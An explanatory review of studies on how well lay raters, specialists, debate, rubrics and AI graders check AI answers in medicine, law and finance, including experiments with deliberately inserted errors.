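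Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments that come closer to grading, using two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after questioning GPT-3.5, and their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. They would have done better by always accepting GPT-3.5's own answer, because the researchers had picked questions so that it was right on three of every four. Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

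In the second experiment, participants had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each and searching the web. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. They averaged 74%, and those who also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up averaged 73%. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

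GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so a rater who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored slightly higher than these participants but caught none of the errors.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is small, but the spread suggests that a developer might gain more by testing generalists and keeping the best than by giving them all AI suggestions. This research isn't especially cheap, though. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question, and a specialist who already knows the answer may need only a few minutes.

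Jain and colleagues got better results by using human verdicts only where an AI grader had low confidence. The grader searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. Its accuracy across all sentences was 87.7%, well above that of the human raters' majority vote. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, however, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the AI verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

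The researchers then tried nine ways of showing raters the AI grader's work on the difficult sentences. Seeing its verdict and reasoning made raters more accurate where it was right and less accurate where it was wrong, with no significant overall gain. The most useful version showed only the search results and quotations from web pages. It raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI grader had judged correctly, and did not lower it on the others. With this help and majority voting, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time.

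The benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided individuals from the same pool reached 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI grader's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. Generalists can improve with practice, but a developer would have to keep testing whether the AI help still makes them more accurate.

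These results apply to claims that people can look up. The labels that Jain and colleagues treated as correct came from careful human raters, not specialists. Checking an answer sentence by sentence also cannot reveal what it leaves out, such as the warning about lithium.

### Debate between AI models

Debate could expose an omission like that. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model judges. If one model argued that ibuprofen is safe for this user, the other would have a strong incentive to mention lithium. The method depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones.

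Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and is right half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both on 68 lay judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, and could question the models, which had relevant sources to cite. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges who were right at first changed their answer about half the time when the model in consultancy argued for the wrong one. A lay rater who reads one persuasive but mistaken answer is in much the same position as those judges.

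Debate had a similar effect in newer experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few lay people know well. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after consultancy. With weighted voting by groups of judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Some judges also answered a related question that the models had not debated. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the rise was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that people had learned something they could apply elsewhere.

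Debate improved people's judgement, but their accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two options. GPT-5.2 answered questions from the same set correctly about 85% of the time before seeing any debate, and 90% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. On questions like these, a developer would get more correct verdicts from GPT-5.2 alone than from lay people who had read a debate. A human judge is more useful when the developer has reason to distrust the model's verdict, but one who is wrong four times in ten is a weak safeguard.

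Jain and colleagues also tried a short form of debate, showing raters two sets of AI reasoning for opposite verdicts on a sentence. This did not improve accuracy, and raters did significantly better with search results and quotations. For checking facts, at least, good evidence may help a lay rater more than a second argument.

### Near-specialists and the AI grader's verdict

How readily graders accept an AI model's view may also depend on how well they know the subject. Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI examined this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026). They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which AI research tools write long reports on computer science questions and an AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores them. The grader scores how well a report covers the necessary points, how relevant its paragraphs are, what share of its claims are fully supported by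 their citations, and what share of its citations support the claim they accompany.

Hwang and colleagues hired five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. On randomly assigned questions, two annotators gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs of reports, and the AI grader agreed with the annotators on 51.6%. The researchers then varied how well the annotators knew the subject. First, the four computer scientists each graded reports on five benchmark questions they had identified as within or near their field. Then all five annotators, including a mathematician with experience of computer science annotation, each wrote five questions on topics they knew very well and graded the resulting reports. Each question had three reports, so there were 60 pairs in the first setting and 75 in the second.

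| Agreement with the AI grader | Questions in or near their field | Their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Which report is better overall | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Average of the four measures | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Claims with full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Citations that support their claim | 50.0% | 50.7% |

The AI grader matched the annotators better overall when the annotators knew the subject less well. Its rank correlations with them were lower on every measure when they graded reports on their own questions, though the percentages for individual measures are mixed. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an AI grader can imitate a researcher with general knowledge of the field better than one who knows the topic in depth.

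The annotators also reviewed 151 disagreements with the AI grader about whether a passage was relevant, drawn from 20 reports on which the two had disagreed strongly. They could often see the AI grader's reasoning, and they could keep their verdict, switch to the AI grader's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time, both on their own questions and on questions in or near their field. They switched more often on questions in or near their field and called the difference subjective more often on their own questions.

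Four of the annotators worked in both settings, so differences between people are less likely to explain the results than if Hwang and colleagues had hired two separate groups. But the questions differed too, and the annotators' own questions may have been harder to grade. The samples are also small. The AI grader agreed with the annotators' overall preference on 39 of 60 pairs in one setting and 43 of 75 in the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The difference in switching was statistically significant, but the test treated the 151 disagreements as separate observations when they came from only 20 reports and at most five people. In the second setting, Hwang and colleagues had to replace Elicit, a research tool whose reports had caused much of the disagreement between people and the AI grader. This probably works in the study's favour, because the change should have raised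 agreement there, yet overall agreement was lower.

The study also doesn't establish who was right. An annotator who switched may have recognised a mistake or may have given in to a plausible explanation. None of the five was a generalist, but if people with doctorates defer more outside their own topic, raters with no training in the field could well defer even more. Hwang and colleagues do, however, suggest that near-specialists may be a better standard than people with deep knowledge of the topic when developers want an AI grader to reflect the judgement of general users.

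### Raters who hand the grading to AI

Some raters go further and let an AI model do the work, as did contractors who were fired from OpenAI projects. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, the original 404 Media report from September, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on various projects. All three said the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught."

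Other contractors check the work for signs of AI, such as repetitive wording or suspiciously fast completion. These reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which the documents call unreliable, or even use Grammarly to write their feedback. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and it removes anyone it catches doing so. The reporting does not establish how many of the ratings, as opposed to written prompts or comments, came from AI.

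Suppose an AI grader misses 30% of serious errors and a person checking the same answers also misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of serious errors will get past both. But if the person pastes each answer into the same model and copies its verdict, close to 30% will get past both, and the developer will have paid for a second check that adds almost nothing. The records will look better than before, because the two graders will agree nearly all the time. If the developer then uses the person's ratings to measure the AI grader's accuracy, it will be comparing the model with itself.

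Raters can easily go from using AI for help to handing it their work. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, relaying interviews by New Scientist, describes a worker, Carol, who began using AI to check her work against the guidelines because she was afraid of losing her income. After that, it became easier to run everything through a language model. Another worker, Alice, said only the most careless people get caught.

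Developers who want raters to use AI can reduce the problem by having them record a verdict before they see the model's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance on AI. Developers can also show raters evidence without a verdict, and mix in answers with known errors to find out who is still checking. They would need to take the same measures with specialists, who can paste answers into a chatbot too.

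## The case for specialist-written criteria applied by an AI grader

Specialists can also write a rubric for each question in advance, and an AI grader then applies it to every model's answers. OpenAI used this method in 2025 for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria from 262 physicians. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, did the same for law and finance in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025).

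Supporters of this method agree that grading needs specialist knowledge, but they don't think a specialist has to read every answer.

### How rubric scoring works

In *PRBench*, a lawyer or finance professional writes a question like those they or their clients would ask, along with 10 to 30 criteria for the answer. Each criterion describes one thing that a grader can mark as present or absent, and it must contain all the information needed to do so. For example, "States that the claim must be filed within two years" would be a better criterion than "Gives the correct deadline for suing", which would require the grader to know the deadline.

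Desirable features earn 1 to 10 points, and faults cost 1 to 10. One criterion, for example, deducts points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code where it is irrelevant. A second specialist reviews and edits the rubric. The AI grader then marks each criterion met or not met, and the answer's score is

(points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (total positive points available).

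For the user on lithium who asks what to take for a sore knee, a pharmacist might write the rubric below. A model's answer might meet every criterion except the warning.

| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise lithium to a toxic level | +10 | Not met |
| Suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen) | +5 | Met |
| Advises asking a pharmacist before taking any new painkiller | +3 | Met |
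| Says that a hot, swollen knee with a fever needs urgent care | +2 | Met |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 | Met |

The answer earns 5 + 3 + 2 − 8 = 2 of a possible 20 points, a score of 0.1. If it had not recommended ibuprofen, it would have scored 0.5. An answer that gave only the warning would also score 0.5, so the results depend heavily on the point values the pharmacist chose.

An answer that only recommended ibuprofen would score −0.4. The model's overall score is the average over all cases, or 0 if that average is negative. It can't exceed 1, because no answer can earn more than the positive total. Individual scores can stay below zero, so a dangerous answer lowers the average more than an empty one does. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.4 average 0.33, but would average 0.47 if the −0.4 counted as 0.

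### Specialist time that developers can reuse

For *PRBench*, 182 professionals produced 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Akyürek and colleagues then tested 20 models three times each, which required 66,000 answers and about 1.16 million verdicts on individual criteria. At one minute per verdict, a specialist would have needed about ten working years to mark them. OpenAI's o4-mini did the marking instead, and it can mark the next model's answers without further work from the professionals. In *GDPval*, by contrast, each new model requires about another working year of comparisons by specialists.

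AI grading is also cheap. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) spent $723 on grading for an experiment with nearly 14,000 altered answers to medical questions, or about five cents each.

A developer also learns more from rubric scores, which show the points each memo missed, than from a specialist's preference for one memo over another. When Akyürek and colleagues grouped similar criteria, they found that GPT-5 scored 0.64 on a group about international corporate tax law and Grok 4 scored 0.16. Other specialists can also inspect the criteria and object to them, which is harder to do with an unexplained preference.

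### How closely AI graders match specialists

The method depends on the AI grader applying the criteria much as a specialist would. To test this, Akyürek and colleagues had two specialists and several AI models mark answers to 101 of the tasks. Average kappa with the specialists was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the specialists themselves. Macro F1 was slightly higher between the two specialists, at 0.813, than between the specialists and either o4-mini or GPT-4.1, at about 0.80.

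These results suggest that replacing one specialist with o4-mini would hardly change how often two graders agree on a criterion. But a kappa of 0.59 still means considerable disagreement. The researchers also pooled the verdicts on all criteria, so a mistake about an essential point counted the same as one about an optional detail.

Akyürek and colleagues report that both of their macro F1 figures are higher than those published for HealthBench. The AI grader in *LiveMedBench* also fell further short of the physicians, so an AI grader that matches specialists on one benchmark may not match them on another.

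AI graders seem to agree more when criteria are specific, because specific criteria leave less for the grader to decide. Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 grade the same HealthBench answers. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 85% to 90% of criteria, with kappas from 0.71 to 0.80. Kappa was 0.75 or higher on criteria that a physician had written for a single conversation, but only 0.31 to 0.61 on the 34 general criteria that HealthBench reuses across conversations.

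### What the grader has to be told

An AI grader that receives no criteria has to apply its own standard for a good answer. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 questions in its field, and GPT-4 made the same comparisons without a rubric. GPT-4 agreed with the specialists 64% of the time in dietetics and 60% in mental health, while the specialists agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time.

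Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points, or one question in 25, in each field. But the same instruction lowered its agreement with the psychologists about which answer was clearer from 70% to 40%.

The graders' explanations help account for the gap. GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the specialists wanted something a client could take in. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it used a couple of vague symptoms to tell someone what condition they probably had. GPT-4 often missed such faults. A rubric could include this one as a negative criterion, so the study partly supports having specialists write the criteria. But the study was small, and the model is now several generations old.

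A reference answer can supply some of the missing knowledge. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Michael Krumdick and colleagues describe BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with answers written by finance professionals. The professionals also judged whether 1,200 AI responses to these and other questions were correct. Without a reference, AI graders agreed closely with the professionals only on questions the graders could answer correctly themselves. Giving the graders the professionals' answers largely solved this problem. A small model with a good reference agreed with the professionals more closely than GPT-4o did with an AI-written one.

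An AI grader without a reference is therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, where the models being tested are also most likely to be wrong. High average agreement can hide this if most questions are easy.

Criteria that name particular facts have a similar effect. Farrow and colleagues tested AI graders on 490 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible false one. With 12 general criteria, such as whether the answer was medically accurate, GPT-4.1 scored the correct answer higher in 71% of pairs, and Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, did so in 47%. With about 29 specific criteria per question, the figures rose to 79% and 75%. The smaller model nearly caught up because the criteria supplied the facts it needed. The test was unusually favourable, though, because AI models had written the specific criteria with access to the same research abstract that the correct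 answer came from.

In a Polish experiment, an AI grader went badly wrong even though it had both criteria and a correct analysis. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from a description of a case. To pass, they need at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The official committee marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o also marked them, using the correct legal analysis of the case and criteria taken from the committee's documents.

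| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total from the committee (out of 100) | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Total from GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| Legal provisions, committee (out of 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal provisions, GPT-4o | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Language and style, committee (out of 10) | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Language and style, GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The committee would have failed all three models. Their judgments looked convincing at first glance, but the committee found nonexistent articles of law, misapplied provisions and irrelevant case law. GPT-4o came close to the committee on the language of the two better judgments but gave all three nearly full marks for their use of the law. Its scores also had a range of only 5 points, compared with the committee's 29.

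The criteria were eight broad headings, each with a maximum score. Under "legal provisions", GPT-4o had to decide whether a judgment used existing, necessary and applicable laws, but the heading did not list those laws or set a deduction for using a wrong one. The correct analysis may have contained that information, but GPT-4o still had to work out which differences from it mattered, which is much harder than checking whether an answer cites a named article.

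The experiment covers only three judgments in one case, and GPT-4o is an old model. The committee also marked the judgments after the human candidates had finished, so it presumably knew that AI had written them. Still, the 77-point difference on Bielik's judgment is hard to explain by the committee's strictness alone.

### Single errors that leave the score unchanged

A different weakness of rubrics with specific criteria is that they can miss errors no criterion covers. Suppose a model tells the lithium user to take 10 grams of paracetamol at once instead of 1 gram. That could cause serious liver damage, but the answer still meets the criterion "Suggests paracetamol". Two pharmacists and an AI grader who marked only the five criteria in the table could agree on all of them and still give this answer the same score as one with the right dose.

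Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens with published rubrics. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Another model, which did not see the rubric, then put a single error into a copy of each answer. The researchers drew the 13 types of error from earlier studies and revised them with advice from clinicians. Automatic checks rejected edits that changed too much or were unlikely to affect the patient's care. An AI grader then scored both versions separately with the benchmark's own rubric.

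On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher than the version with an added error in only 31.1% of 1,921 pairs. The two scored the same in 57.7%, and the version with the error scored higher in 11.2%. Scores were the same in 76.6% of pairs on LiveMedBench and 89.2% on HealthBench Professional. HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven on HealthBench, so a given error is less likely to affect any of them.

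To find out whether the errors mattered, the researchers showed 117 of the HealthBench pairs to a panel of five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two panel members reviewed each pair, with the altered passage highlighted. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer said the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. One altered answer suggested aspirin for a child with an ear infection, but aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children, a rare but dangerous condition.

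The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. Many of their disagreements were about changes such as an invented study supporting a true statement. One reviewer might think the study would persuade a patient to accept treatment, while the other might think it would make no difference.

Results on HealthBench varied widely by type of error. The table lists eight of the 13 types. The third column shows how often a majority of three AI models judged that the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content.

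| Error added to the answer | Original scored higher | Same score | No relevant criterion | Reviews that said it could affect care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting when the patient needs prompt care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 24% | 100% |
| Recommends a treatment that contradicts the evidence | 60.5% | 34.0% | 45% | 94% |
| Recommends something unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 47% | 94% |
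| Leaves out an important step | 33.6% | 55.8% | 35% | 94% |
| Gives the wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 41% | 78% |
| Gives the wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 72% | 100% |
| Invents a study or guideline | 18.8% | 65.6% | 95% | 50% |
| Gives the wrong threshold for acting | 15.8% | 71.9% | 88% | 100% |

In every review of a wrong dose or threshold, the reviewer said the error could affect care, but the rubrics seldom penalised these errors. The percentages in the last column are rough because the reviewers saw only nine pairs of each type.

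Better AI graders may help a little. On a similar set of altered HealthBench answers, GPT-4.1 scored the original higher in 30.8% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39.8% and GLM 5.2 in 40.9%. But GLM 5.2 also scored the altered answer higher in 17.2% of pairs, compared with about 9% for the other two.

Grading with the rubrics also caught fewer errors in answers from stronger models. When the researchers altered answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model with a low HealthBench score, the original scored higher than the altered version in 46.7% of pairs, compared with 30.8% for o3. This is partly because o3 writes longer answers, in which errors were harder to catch. *GDPval*'s automated grader also agreed less with specialists on work by more capable models.

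These errors were deliberate, and models may make different ones in practice. Nobody checked whether o3's original answers already contained mistakes. A benchmark could also miss many errors and still rank models correctly, if the better models make fewer of the errors it misses. But a hospital can't learn much about whether a model gives safe doses from a score that usually stays the same when the dose is wrong.

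### Errors that the rubric's author did not foresee

Most of these failures happen because a rubric only detects the errors its author foresaw. A doctor writing criteria for a question about chest pain will think of urgent care, so the rubric is likely to penalise an answer that tells the patient to wait. But the doctor cannot list every wrong dose, wrong threshold and made-up study that a model might include. Broad headings like those in the Polish exam cover unforeseen errors, but the AI grader has to find them using its own knowledge.

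High agreement between AI graders and specialists does not rule this problem out, because both use the same criteria. In *PRBench*, independent specialists also reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them as accurate, relevant and well constructed. This review provides good evidence about the listed criteria, and would help to catch one that assumed another country's rules, but it reveals little about whether any are missing. To find out whether a rubric is sufficient, specialists would have to read answers without it and look for serious errors that it had failed to catch.

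Some errors go undetected even when the rubric has a relevant criterion. When an answer was altered to omit something, the HealthBench rubric had a relevant criterion in 65% of cases, but the original answer scored higher than the altered one in only 34%. Either the criteria were too loosely worded or the AI grader misapplied them. When the alteration changed a drug's dose, criteria that mentioned the drug favoured the original answer only about 23 percentage points more often than the altered one. The researchers counted these criteria as relevant even if they did not state the dose.

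Adding criteria does not by itself solve the problem. On HealthBench questions with more criteria, the two versions received the same score less often, but when the scores differed, they more often favored the wrong version. Among pairs with different scores, the original scored higher in 88% of those graded with the shortest rubrics (about 2 to 6 criteria) and 68% of those graded with the longest (16 to 31). Each irrelevant criterion is another point on which the AI grader can mark two identical passages differently.

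Gaps in a rubric can also affect the models that developers train with it. Farrow and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less accurate.

One possible remedy is to add criteria for common types of error. Farrow and colleagues turned their 13 error types into negative criteria and gave them to GPT-4.1. It flagged 86.4% of the answers that sent patients to emergency care unnecessarily and 61.8% of those with a treatment error, and almost never raised either objection to the original answers. But it flagged only 30.8% of wrong doses, 16.7% of wrong thresholds and 2.2% of omissions. A general criterion about wrong doses did not give it the correct dose to check against.

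GPT-4.1 also flagged 90.6% of answers with invented evidence, but this result is misleading because the model seems to have objected to almost any specific study, real or invented. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still called 29 of them fabricated. It did the same with 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024.

The researchers had more success when they let the grader search the web. They tested this on 380 HealthBench pairs in which both versions had received the same rubric score, excluding omissions, which a search cannot check. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched Google for each one and judged whether the results supported it. It picked out the added error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and judged it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors missed in rubric grading.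 For wrong doses the figure was 83%.

However, GPT-4.1 also flagged the corresponding passage in the original answer as unsupported in 55.3% of cases. o3 may have made real mistakes in some of those passages. Without a more reliable source than a general web search, a qualified person would have to check which flagged claims were wrong.

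## The case for checking official sources and calculations directly

Many professional questions can be checked against a better source than a general web search. Drugs have official labels, tax returns have published forms and instructions, and statutes set the deadlines for suing. People who favour checking these sources directly argue that nobody's opinion, even a specialist's, should decide a question that an authoritative source can settle. If a pharmacist approves an answer that recommends 10 grams of paracetamol at once, the answer should still be rejected because it contradicts the dosing reference.

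A verdict based on a source is also easier to check later. The grader can record the passage so that anyone who doubts the verdict can read it. When a source changes, a developer who knows which source supports each grade can find the grades that need rechecking.

The argument also applies beyond documents. A calculator can show whether a sum is correct, and records of what happened to patients who took a drug can be better evidence of its effects than a doctor's impression.

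### How much of a medical rubric comes from guidelines

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined how much of physicians' grading already rests on published guidance. They used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, with some manual checks, to look for a guideline or similar document supporting each of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional.

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
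| The document has nothing on the point | 67 |
| The document contradicts the criterion | 28 |
| The document notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| The criterion is not about clinical facts or decisions | 150 |

Leaving out the 150 non-clinical criteria, 89% had support. Kaul and Khurshid lowered this to 86% to allow for mistakes by the AI model.

A grader with the right guidelines could therefore check most of the clinical criteria. But physicians had already decided which parts of a long guideline matter for a particular patient, which is harder than finding a passage that supports a known criterion. Some of the 150 non-clinical criteria are about asking the user for more information, which is also part of the professional standard. Someone would have to read each of the 28 contradictions to find out whether the physician made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the guideline.

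Kaul and Khurshid suspect that physicians who write grading criteria may rely on documents instead of their own experience. If so, a developer who pays physicians to write criteria is partly paying them to look things up. In practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, according to large studies that Kaul and Khurshid cite. Outdated training probably explains some of the gap. But one study found that doctors may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which suggests that some departures reflect extra care.

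*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google researchers built directly from medical guidance. They used Gemini to turn 436 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, into patient scenarios with grading criteria. For treatment, Gemini converted each article into a decision tree and wrote scenarios for different paths through it. For an irregular heartbeat, for example, one path leads to an electric shock if the patient is unstable, and another leads to blood thinners and drugs that control the heart rate if the patient is stable. An AI grader then scored each answer from 1 to 4 by how seriously it departed from the guidance.

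The main test has 3,200 scenarios, far more than physicians could easily write. The researchers used physicians' ratings of answers to another 200 scenarios to help adjust the AI grader. Nine primary care physicians also worked through those 200 scenarios, and only 50.5% of their plans fully followed the guidance. When the physicians could consult AI recommendations, the figure rose to 70.0%, mainly because they left less out. Some of the unaided plans that departed from the guidance may have been reasonable. Gemini models wrote the criteria, answered the questions and graded the answers, so a passage they all misread could go unnoticed despite the automatic checks.

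### What labels and guidelines leave out

Drug labels list approved uses and known risks, and their legal purpose is to limit how manufacturers market a drug. They don't cover off-label use, which is treatment for a purpose the regulator hasn't approved. In some fields, off-label use accounts for 30% to 80% of prescriptions.

Kaul and Khurshid show how this can put a wrong answer into a benchmark. Doctors gave ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, to a woman with repeated pancreatitis and an unusual variant of the cystic fibrosis gene, and her pancreatitis resolved. Kaul and Khurshid turned the published case into a multiple-choice question, listed "ineffective" as the correct answer and ran the question through the automatic checks used for RxQA, a benchmark about medicines. Gemini, working from the drug's label, confirmed the wrong answer. When it also had the case report, it chose "effective,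 with low certainty". A single case is weak evidence that the drug works, but the label gave no good reason to conclude that it doesn't. Pharmacists also review RxQA's questions and might have caught the mistake.

Guidelines can mislead a grader in a different way. In another published case, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet, a side effect of the heart drug diltiazem. The furosemide she took for the swelling was worsening her low potassium. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that cites medical guidelines and research, recommended more furosemide and two additional kinds of drug. Much of its plan followed the heart failure guidelines, so a grader who compared the two line by line could easily have passed it. To recognise the problem, the grader would have had to ask whether one of her existing drugs had caused the swelling.

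Statutes also leave some questions unanswered. If a law requires notice within a "reasonable" time, any grader can confirm the wording, but a lawyer who knows the relevant cases may be needed to judge whether eleven days was reasonable.

### Treatment outcomes as the standard

Because guidelines and labels have these limits, Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI should be tested mainly on what happens to patients. They compare this with the 1990s, when medicine began to rely less on individual experts' opinions and more on accumulated evidence, and trials paid more attention to outcomes such as deaths than to laboratory measurements. They also point out that doctors learn less from experience than one might expect, because they never see what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

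Agreement among doctors doesn't solve this problem. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was factually accurate in 5,105 cases, and all three agreed in 3,380. Even if those shared verdicts were right, the published agreement figures don't show who was right in the other cases. GPT-4.1 could have been wrong in all of them, which would put its accuracy at 66% and the clinicians' at about 88%, or right in all of them, which would put its accuracy at 100% and theirs at about 79%.

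Kaul and Khurshid propose testing models by asking them to predict the results of completed randomised trials. Where no trial exists, developers could use patient records that the model hasn't seen. Among 4,609 published evaluations of language models in medicine, Kaul and Khurshid found only 16 reusable benchmarks that tested knowledge of treatment against real outcomes.

Outcome data would be a strong check on claims about how well a treatment works, but it has limits. A trial measures the average effect on the people who took part, and a frail patient with three other illnesses may not have qualified. In ordinary medical records, doctors chose who got which drug, so a drug given to sicker patients may look harmful even if it helped them. Whether a longer life is worth more side effects is a question of values. Kaul and Khurshid themselves accept that people have to judge empathy, social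 norms and ethics.

Better advice may also fail to produce a measurable difference in outcomes. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in primary care in which an AI system improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days. The plans may not have been better in ways that mattered to patients, or the trial may have been too small or too short to detect a benefit. Outcomes are even harder to judge advice by in law, where a client can lose after excellent advice and nobody can rerun the case with a different lawyer.

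### Fact-checkers and medical experts on the same answers

If published sources settled most questions, people who look claims up would usually agree with people who know the field. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had both kinds of reviewer judge the same passages. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, including 140 from a model they had told to insert a factual error, and split the answers into sections at the line breaks.

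Eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers and six AI researchers made the first pass, marking the sections for errors. At least two annotators judged each of 1,741 sections containing a claim, but they unanimously found an error in only six of them.

GPT-5 also checked the sections. Cecil and Freedman then chose 834 for a second review because they showed signs of a possible error. The annotators had disagreed on 402 of them, and in 389 only GPT-5 had flagged a problem. Another 35 came from answers with a planted error that both the annotators and GPT-5 had missed. In the remaining eight, the annotators had found an error that GPT-5 had missed.

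Two groups from Prolific reviewed all 834 sections. The 21 medical experts, who earned $130 an hour, relied on what they already knew. The 156 fact-checkers, who earned about $30 an hour, had to find published evidence. Both groups could revise or qualify their first impression after reading comments from the annotators and GPT-5. In the end, the medical experts found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. Before seeing any comments, the medical experts called the error major in 35% of their judgments.

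The table gives the share of errors that each kind of first-pass annotator caught, taking each group of reviewers in turn as the standard.

| | Errors found by medical experts | Errors found by fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 35% |
| Students | 22% | 23% |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 11% |
| All first-pass annotators | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 80% |

The medical professionals caught the fewest errors. This may be because the students and AI researchers had to consult at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. But the groups judged different sections, which were not randomly assigned. GPT-5 had an advantage because its objections helped decide which sections got a second review. In nine new runs, it typically caught 67% of the errors found by medical experts and 74% of those found by fact-checkers, still far more than the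 annotators caught.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the annotators missed. The reviewers read comments alleging an error before they finished their reviews, and a mistaken comment may have persuaded some of them. They also counted false citations as errors, although the annotators had been told they need not check citations. But no reviewer saw the sections that had raised no suspicion, and some of those may contain errors too. Because of how Cecil and Freedman selected the 834 sections, the high share with errors is not an estimate of how often chatbots are wrong.

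The two groups of reviewers reached the same verdict on 73% of the sections, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.18. In 18% of sections, only the medical experts found an error, and in 9%, only the fact-checkers did. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the experts drew on clinical experience that published sources don't capture. But nobody established which group was right, and the experts were not consistent with each other. Two of them agreed on 81% of the 114 sections they both reviewed, but they both found no error in only two sections. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on about 67% of a different set of 203 sections.

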